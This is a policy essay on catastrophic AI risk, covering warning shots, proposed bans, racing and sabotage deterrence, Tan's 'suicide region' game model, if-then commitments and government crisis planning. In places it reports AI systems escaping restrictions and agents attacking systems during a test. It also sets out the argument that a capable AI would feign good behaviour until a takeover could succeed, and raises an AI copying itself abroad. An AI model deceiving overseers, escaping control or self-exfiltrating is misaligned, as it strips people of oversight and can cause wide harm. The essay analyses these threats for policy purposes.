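Some people expect a warning shot to change policy where argument has failed. A warning shot is a limited harmful event that people take as evidence that a much larger one is possible. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, has described how crises can lead to international agreements. For example, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the idea of a test ban came before the crisis, and the two countries had been negotiating one since 1958. The White House took a similar step in September 2026, when it agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

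*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues in its online materials that clear warnings may never come or people may misread them. An AI system capable enough to take control would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so its first obvious attempt might be the one that succeeds. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a fire alarm is useful partly because everyone hears it and knows that nobody will look foolish for leaving the building. He expected no event to do this for advanced AI.

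For a warning shot to change policy, people must notice the event, trace it to AI, see it as a sign of something worse and have a suitable measure ready. If each of these has a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. People noticed the Hugging Face attack and traced it to AI. It was harder to see as a sign of something worse, because the agents seemed to be trying to understand a test, and a reader could interpret the attack as either a bad experiment or an early loss of control.

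How much such an incident should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would be under each view they consider possible. Suppose a minister thinks current safety methods are equally likely to fail or to keep improving. If the incident was 80 per cent likely with failing methods and 40 per cent likely with improving ones, it should raise the minister's estimate of the chance of failure from 50 to 67 per cent. If careless testing made the incident 70 per cent likely even with improving methods, the estimate should rise only to 53 per cent.

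The outages of November 2026 are even more ambiguous. Sanders said they might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns" in critical infrastructure. The administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks, and Trump was not worried. Some lawmakers wanted the president to restore a board that had reviewed large cyber incidents under Biden. Restoring it would take little effort and would make future warnings easier to interpret, whichever side is right about these outages.

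Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about the most dangerous systems but underestimate the value of smaller incidents. OpenAI changed its plans after two attacks or escapes that did limited harm. But it did so voluntarily, and a company that fixes the fault behind one incident may conclude it has dealt with the wider danger, much as NASA did with the shuttle's seals.

### Have AI researchers cried wolf?

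AI companies have sometimes warned about models that later seemed harmless. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might misuse it. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The models that followed GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe either, although more than 30,000 people had signed the letter asking companies not to build them yet.

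In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei concedes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through social media, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. Critics have accused his own company of hype and of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors.

However, the fact that some people exaggerate the risk does not show that it is low. In *On the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic objects that the idea of a powerful AI single-mindedly pursuing one goal is a carefully argued conclusion, and that Amodei dismisses it as a hidden assumption. The argument for that conclusion still needs an answer, no matter who made it most loudly.

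Quiet years are also weak evidence against most of the warnings, just as quiet nights were weak evidence against the boy's 5 per cent chance of a wolf. If the middle of Hinton's range, 15 per cent, is spread evenly over thirty years, there was a 98 per cent chance of three years without a disaster even if he is right. The letter of March 2023 mainly asked for time, arguing that nobody could reliably control more powerful models. The break-ins of 2026 support that concern, though they are far from showing that AI could cause human extinction.

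Another reply is that the people who give the warnings have lost something by doing so. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt it competitively, and 867 employees signed the July letter under their own names. The evidence from Anthropic is less clear. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that the company first sold shares to the public in November and released new frontier models that month. Its share price rose 5 per cent on the day that Amodei announced the delay. Investors in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday had a different worry. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in those firms dropped after Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

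Some news coverage overstates the warnings. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) describes Anthropic as halting development of its most advanced models, but the company had only postponed the main training of one model by at least six weeks. Readers who believe the article's description may see the company's next release as proof that the alarm was false.

Sanders answered the charge by saying he "would rather be safe than sorry". That is a reason to act on an uncertain warning, as in the cost–loss rule, but it doesn't show which action is safe. A ban also has risks, and someone who fears those more could give the same reason for opposing it.

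### Warnings, incidents, elections or commerce?

Incidents have had the clearest effects, mostly inside companies. OpenAI paused its training in September, soon after a model escaped its restrictions, and cited safety and security. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was similar, but the evidence came from the company's own tests, before anyone outside was harmed. Neither decision required a new law or a change in public opinion.

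Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. Amodei says that no security incident prompted it, so the stated cause is his worry about the pace of progress. The timing also suited Anthropic, which had just sold its shares and was about to face a Democratic Congress. Amodei's statement is weak evidence for or against either explanation because he is describing his own company's motives.

The July letter may have mattered because companies compete for the people who signed it. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies soon take more interest. If this is true, a thousand employees can put pressure on managers in a way that outside campaigners can't. But Amodei had already asked for binding tests in June, so the letter can at most have helped turn that request into one for a slower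 pace.

Elections explain the restrictions on data centres and the better prospects of Sanders's bill. Commercial pressure probably explains most of the moves away from restriction. Anthropic explicitly tied its February retreat to its competitors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models throughout the autumn. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want common standards, because they would keep a cautious company from losing customers to a reckless one.

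The White House accord had several possible causes within a few weeks of one another, including two incidents at OpenAI, Amodei's September essay and the approaching midterms. Comparing countries cannot show which of these mattered, because no other country had the same companies and elections without the break-ins. China, the other main developer, differs in too many other ways. The same problem affects the 2023 executive order, which followed both the open letters and the sudden success of ChatGPT.

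Comparisons within the country would be more informative. Researchers could check whether state legislators who had already voted on AI bills changed their votes after July 2026, and whether votes changed more in states where an incident had disrupted local services. They could also compare companies that had incidents with those that received the same warnings but had no incidents. A smaller test will come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start the postponed training. If it delays again while its rivals go ahead, commercial pressure will be a poor explanation.

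## The arguments over drastic AI measures

The ban that Sanders wants is one of four main policies proposed for the most advanced AI. Other people want their country to develop AI faster than its rivals, to threaten sabotage against any rival that gets close to superintelligence, or to regulate AI gradually. Supporters of one policy often call the others a gamble, largely because they assume different baselines.

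| Policy | Baseline that supporters assume | Best outcome | Worst outcome | Reversible? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or enforced pause | Companies build superintelligence that nobody can control | Development resumes once it is safe | A secret project succeeds anyway, or enforcement leads to war | Yes, but the delayed benefits come too late for some people | Before anyone builds such a system |
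| Faster development | A hostile rival builds it first | A friendly country leads and has time for safety work | Both sides neglect safety and lose control | Not once an uncontrollable system is running | Before the rival succeeds |
| Threats of sabotage | One country tries to dominate the rest | No country dares to try | A mistaken attack starts a war | The threat is, an attack is not | Before the rival's project is too advanced to stop |
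| Gradual regulation | Progress leaves time to learn from mistakes | Rules improve at little cost | AI advances faster than the rules | Mostly | None, unless progress speeds up sharply |

### Banning superintelligence

By September 2026, politicians in Britain and the United States were promoting bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The British bill would ban it at home and require the government to seek an international ban, according to Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). Miotti has also given American congressional offices a draft bill that would leave other AI development legal.

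Miotti assumes that companies will build superintelligence unless governments stop them. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he argues that no technical method for controlling it is in sight and that little time is left to act. He therefore thinks that slowing down would not reduce the danger.

Whether Miotti is right depends on what safety researchers could do with the extra time. If the chance of losing control is 50 per cent now, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, five more years would reduce the risk to about 30 per cent. If each year removed only a hundredth, the risk would still be about 48 per cent. By objecting to a slower pace, Miotti in effect predicts that safety research will achieve almost nothing. If so, a ban would also have to last indefinitely, because nobody would learn to build superintelligence safely.

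In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member of Britain's upper house, supports a pause until scientists agree that development is safe and the public backs it. He admits that the major military powers have a clear incentive to use superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. But he points out that they could also lose control of their own military systems, which no country wants.

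*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. For example, AI could help to develop a universal vaccine, and a ban might prevent that. This objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, since less capable systems might be enough to design the vaccine. But if regulators can't tell in advance which systems will be superintelligent, they may forbid many useful ones, which strengthens the objection.

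A common argument for a ban is that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock (2026) reply in *Radical Optionality* that advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If AI would add 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction and remove 1 point of risk from other causes, a ban that works lowers the total risk, but if the two figures are swapped, the ban raises it. Judging a ban by its effect on extinction risk therefore requires estimates of both effects of AI.

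Winter and Bullock also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. Miotti answers that a national ban must come with international agreements and a policy of deterring anyone from breaking them. These measures make the ban more likely to work, but its supporters may have to threaten other countries.

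### Racing a rival or threatening to stop it

The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner made a well-known case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. As Winter and Bullock describe it, he expects the American government to bar private companies from working on the most advanced AI and to spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. He assumes that China will otherwise catch up, and argues that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe.

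The argument works only if the country keeps its lead during the race. A country that is twelve months ahead could spend up to twelve months on extra safety work and still finish first. If its rival speeds up in response to the race and the lead shrinks to four months, the country has less time for safety work than it had before.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterring such races with the threat of sabotage. If one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals could disable the project by methods ranging from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed.

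A threat that works may produce steady, predictable restraint, but carrying it out is a high-variance measure, partly because the attacker might have misread its rival's intentions. Suppose that a country starts a real bid for dominance in 5 per cent of years. Its rival's spies detect 90 per cent of real bids, but also raise the alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. About 32 per cent of their alarms would be correct, so if the rival attacked after every alarm, it would usually hit a project that was not a bid for dominance.

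Governments may face this choice even if none adopts sabotage as a policy. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt rivals to attack first. They suggest that governments clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from rapidly expanding automated AI research, and rehearse such a crisis in war games.

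### Regulating as problems appear

Supporters of gradual regulation expect to have time to correct mistakes. The laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all rely on companies' own safety plans and incident reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines for these reports. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

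These limits suit the current pace of progress better than a much faster one. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems took over all AI research and nothing else held them back, progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months. The estimate relies on limited data and simplified assumptions. But at that speed, AI would advance as much during a 72-hour delay as it now does in a month, and a law that took two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of progress at the current pace.

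Chan and colleagues also find that existing reporting rules do not adequately cover AI systems that companies use internally for research. These systems are the most likely to cause the sudden acceleration, so a regulator who followed every public release could still miss it.

### Why each side thinks the other is gambling

Suppose continued development yields 100 points if it goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. A ban has a 0.8 probability of yielding 60 points, which is below 100 because people forgo some benefits, and a 0.2 probability of driving research into secret military projects, which yields 10 points.

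| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 50 | 20 |
| Development with a 2% chance of disaster | 98 | 14 |
| Development with a 20% chance of disaster | 80 | 40 |

For someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent, the ban has a wider spread of outcomes than development and a lower average. For someone who puts it at 20 per cent, development has twice the spread of the ban. Each can therefore reasonably call the other's choice the gamble. If only averages mattered, the second person would still choose development unless they scored the disaster at −150 points or worse, as they might if it meant human extinction.

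Deadlines intensify the dispute. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports Hinton's warning that Congress may have about a year left to act, and says Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded that it not wait until 2027. In the same article, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, says that superintelligence is arriving and that people's actions over the next year will matter greatly. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

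A short deadline mainly counts against gradual regulation and any plan that takes years to prepare. It doesn't favour a ban in particular. If superintelligence is a year away, a supporter of racing has more reason to hurry, and a government that relies on sabotage has less time to decide whether to attack.

### Playing to your outs

People who think that disaster is almost certain may see no point in cautious plans. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI. He suggested that people aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving the log odds of survival. For a chance of survival p,

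log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds about one unit on this scale, as does raising it from 33 to 50 per cent. The scale can keep people motivated when the chances are tiny, but it can also mislead them about what they have achieved, because the first improvement adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds about 17.

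The forum user landfish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. "Play to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an out is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards from the 40 left in her deck. A move that wins only if she draws one of them gives her a 5 per cent chance of winning, while a move that reduces her losses but can't win gives her none. She should therefore plan as if the right card were coming, which is another form of bold play.

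Landfish thinks that people worried about AI should reason similarly and spend much of their time looking for outs, such as new safety methods or policies that would give them more time, rather than bet on one clever scheme. Landfish answers the worry that this attitude encourages violence by saying that most violent plans are very unlikely to work.

Several people on the forum objected that a card player knows which cards are left, whereas nobody knows all the ways in which humanity might survive. A drastic plan could ruin a solution that its supporters hadn't thought of. Let s be the chance that the drastic plan works, u the chance that there is an unknown solution, and c the chance that a cautious approach would find and use it. If the drastic plan would ruin the unknown solution, it is better only if

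s > u × c

Suppose the drastic plan has a 5 per cent chance of working and c is 60 per cent. The plan is then better only if u is below about 8 per cent, so its supporters have to be more than 91 per cent sure that no other solution exists. That much certainty is hard to justify in a new field.

One critic added that it is much easier to invent a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem, so a few desperate people could outweigh many sensible ones. If 20 groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful plan is necessary, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Landfish replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. The example is not very reassuring, because the attack still killed more than a dozen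 people.

The idea is most useful for choosing among plans that do little harm if they fail. A researcher who works on a safety method that is unlikely to work loses some time if it fails, but a government that starts a war to prevent superintelligence may destroy the chance to prevent it by peaceful agreement.

### The suicide region

A country might deploy a dangerous AI system even if it knows that doing so is bad on average. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a game to show how this could happen. Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the mental work people can). Both care only about average results, and the game ends when one deploys its system.

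The system is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π, and deploying it costs I. The country that deploys first is the leader. The other is the follower, which receives a share S of the value. If the system is unsafe, each country suffers a disaster that costs it D. The payoffs are

leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

A country deploys if it would rather lead than follow. The expected cost of the disaster, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. The country deploys if

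V > I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

For illustration, let V be 100 points, π 0.5, D 200 and I 10, and let the winner take everything, so that S is zero. Then

leader = 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60

follower = −0.5 × 200 = −100

Each country would rather lose 60 points than 100, so both deploy, although they would have lost nothing if neither had. Under the formula, they will race for any system worth more than 20 points. Compared with neither deploying, however, a country breaks even only if the system is worth at least 220 points. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 the suicide region. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until the value reached 420.

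During the Cold War nuclear standoff, a country that held back from attacking could expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason not to start one. In Tan's model, however, holding back provides no protection, because the rival's system can cause the same disaster.

Tan concludes that a warning shot would probably not slow the race. Suppose an accident convinces both countries that a disaster would cost 400 points instead of 200. The leader now expects to lose 160 points and the follower 200. Leading is still better by 40 points, and both countries still race for any system worth more than 20. But the value needed to break even rises to 420, so the suicide region widens.

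An accident could also show that AI is harder to control than people thought, which would lower π, the chance of a safe system. But if π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the countries would still race for any system worth more than 40 points. In this example, they would stop only if they thought π was below 0.1.

A warning shot may even speed up the race if a country believes its own system is safer than its rival's. The country then has another reason to deploy first, worth the harm from a disaster (D) multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If it puts its own chance at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40, this reason is worth 20 points when D is 200 and 40 points when D is 400. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their companies' part in the race in roughly this way.

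### How much depends on the assumptions

The cost of the disaster cancels only if the country is sure that its rival will deploy when it doesn't. Suppose instead that the rival will do so with probability r, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both countries get zero. In the example,

deploying = −60

waiting = −r × 0.5 × 200 = −100 × r

The country should now wait if it thinks r is below 60 per cent. If the disaster costs 400 points, deploying gives −160 and waiting gives −200 × r, so the country should wait if it thinks r is below 80 per cent. A warning shot that doubled the expected cost of disaster would therefore stop a country that put r at 70 per cent from deploying.

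This could help explain why an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by the RAND Corporation in 2025, reached a more hopeful result. Tan reports that in their model, both countries can keep to an agreement if the expected harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Their model covers the choice before the race begins, while Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. A warning shot is more likely to help if it comes early and each country can see the other reacting to it.

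The assumption that the winner takes everything also matters. If the follower received 40 per cent of the value, the countries would race only for systems worth more than 100 points, rather than 20. If it received about 48 per cent, they would wait as long as the planner would. Tan suggests a treaty that guarantees the loser part of the gains, though a country that had just gained overwhelming power might refuse to share them.

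Rivals now copy advances in AI quite quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A four-month lead seems unlikely to give one country control of the world. But if AI research became ten times as fast, four months would cover as much progress as forty months do today, and that outcome would be more plausible.

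Some AI accidents would harm one country more than the other. A system that wrecked only its developer's power grid would give that developer a private reason for caution. Governments could create a similar reason with a penalty that falls only on the deploying country. In the example, a penalty of 80 points if the system proved unsafe would raise the minimum value worth racing for to 100. A threat of sabotage that set the leader back 40 points on average would have the same effect.

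Tan would require developers to deposit money that they lose if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. This could work for companies, but two rival countries have no higher authority to hold their deposits. He also acknowledges that no company or country could afford a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe.

Tan thinks the model fits the acceleration of AI development in 2024 and 2025, when experts were also giving louder warnings. This fit is weak evidence for the model, because companies that expected large profits and thought a disaster unlikely would have done the same. The model does show that fear alone may not stop a race. It gives weaker support to the claim that warning shots will fail, because a warning shot can change the result if it convinces each side that the other will stop.

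### Promises with a trigger

Preparation can reduce the need to gamble by adding an option. Suppose that, in the running example, advance work would give the government a third measure that reliably yields 55 points after the crisis, compared with 40 for the steady measure. A government that needs 50 points could then be certain of reaching its goal. With a 10 per cent chance of the crisis, the work is worth up to 1.5 points even to a government that cares only about averages, because the new measure would yield 15 more points after it.

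If-then commitments tie safeguards to test results, so nobody has to predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Companies must pay for the tests and may have to delay a product. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that companies set quite different triggers and that outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has reached one.

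These commitments have held up poorly under pressure. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause because of competition. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites an August *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models had reached dangerous levels. OpenAI had just said that it could no longer rule out the highest level of cyber capability in one of its models. ControlAI, which published the article, campaigns against such models. A company that dismantles a team can also move its work elsewhere. But outsiders can have little confidence in a trigger if the company can reorganise the people who check it just when a model may be reaching that level.

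### Planning for crises that nobody can predict

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for the worst on the list. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this works badly for AI because experts disagree so much about what will happen. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its planners did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

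They instead ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. They consider four types of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyber attacks that use AI. For each type, they combine three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, to get eight scenarios. They then describe each capability as an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model.

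Raters judge whether a capability is relevant to each scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others. A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing much harm, or those that could stop the crisis outright.

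Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most two raters judged each one. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked as the most useful capabilities under most rules. But under the rule that counted only decisive measures, containing deployed models ranked first and mobilising institutions ranked near the bottom. Mengesha and colleagues stress that results from so few ratings are only illustrative.

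The pilot also suggests why preparing for loss of control may be expensive. Some of those scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, none of which had a substitute. If each capability had a 90 per cent chance of being ready, independently of the others, the chance of all 12 being ready would be only about 28 per cent. A government that improved 11 and neglected the twelfth might gain little.

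A small team can draw up such a plan cheaply, but keeping staff, equipment and legal powers ready costs much more. Britain and the United States have used similar methods to plan for other emergencies, but nobody has yet used this one in an AI crisis.

### China's emergency system

China has a national emergency system that it can adapt to AI. The system has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

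Zhang and colleagues argue that if-then commitments would fit the first two phases and that regular tests would provide the early warning. They want regulators to make these policies compulsory, because current Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. In July 2025 a Chinese laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary policy of this kind, with "yellow lines" that call for more safeguards and "red lines" that can stop a model's release or further development.

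The main advantage of this system is that officials already know their roles, since China has used it for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. Developers would have to spend time and money on testing, and the state would gain more control over them. The system's record in other emergencies is also only a rough guide to how well it would work for AI. Unlike an earthquake, an AI system might copy itself to a data centre in another country, so rescue plans that work within China's borders may not be enough.

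### Agreements ready to sign

Countries could also draft agreements before a crisis makes them urgent. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop ways to verify limits on AI development, share information about incidents, and work with data centre operators on options to pause particular research tasks. A draft might specify what inspectors can see, what counts as a violation, and who can order a pause. Diplomats would then have less to negotiate during a short policy window. ControlAI has applied the same strategy to national law by drafting a bill.

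The work needs only researchers and diplomats, but inspections could expose trade or military secrets. Verification could also make the end of a race more dangerous. Tan expects countries to slow down while inspections show that their rivals are far from success. But a country that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the gains.

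The test-ban talks are an encouraging precedent because they began years before the Cuban missile crisis, so the two sides had earlier work to build on after it. They are a limited guide to AI, though, because monitoring stations could detect many nuclear explosions from abroad, while a large AI research project may look like any other work in a data centre.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on being able to impose good ones later, an approach they call radical optionality. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government tests of new models, better security for model files and legal definitions that regulators can update quickly.

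Some writers argue that governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. But the same writers also think governments can't wait for certainty, because it takes years to hire experts and set up secure ways to test models.

Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock think almost any realistic expense would be worthwhile, even with a 95 per cent chance that it achieved nothing. That rule is too generous for choosing between programmes. Experts and political attention are limited, so an agency that devotes them to useless preparations has less of both for useful ones.

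New powers can also do harm before any crisis. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed controls to slow down every company except one that it favours. Expiry dates would limit the damage, but a power could then expire shortly before the government needed it.

No government has tried the whole programme under pressure. The reporting laws in California and New York contain parts of it, but they give officials information without the staff or authority to act on it quickly. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will no longer be enough if very powerful AI is about to arrive and serious dangers are appearing. People who disagree about the baseline will also disagree about whether that time has come, unless the government has decided beforehand what evidence would count.
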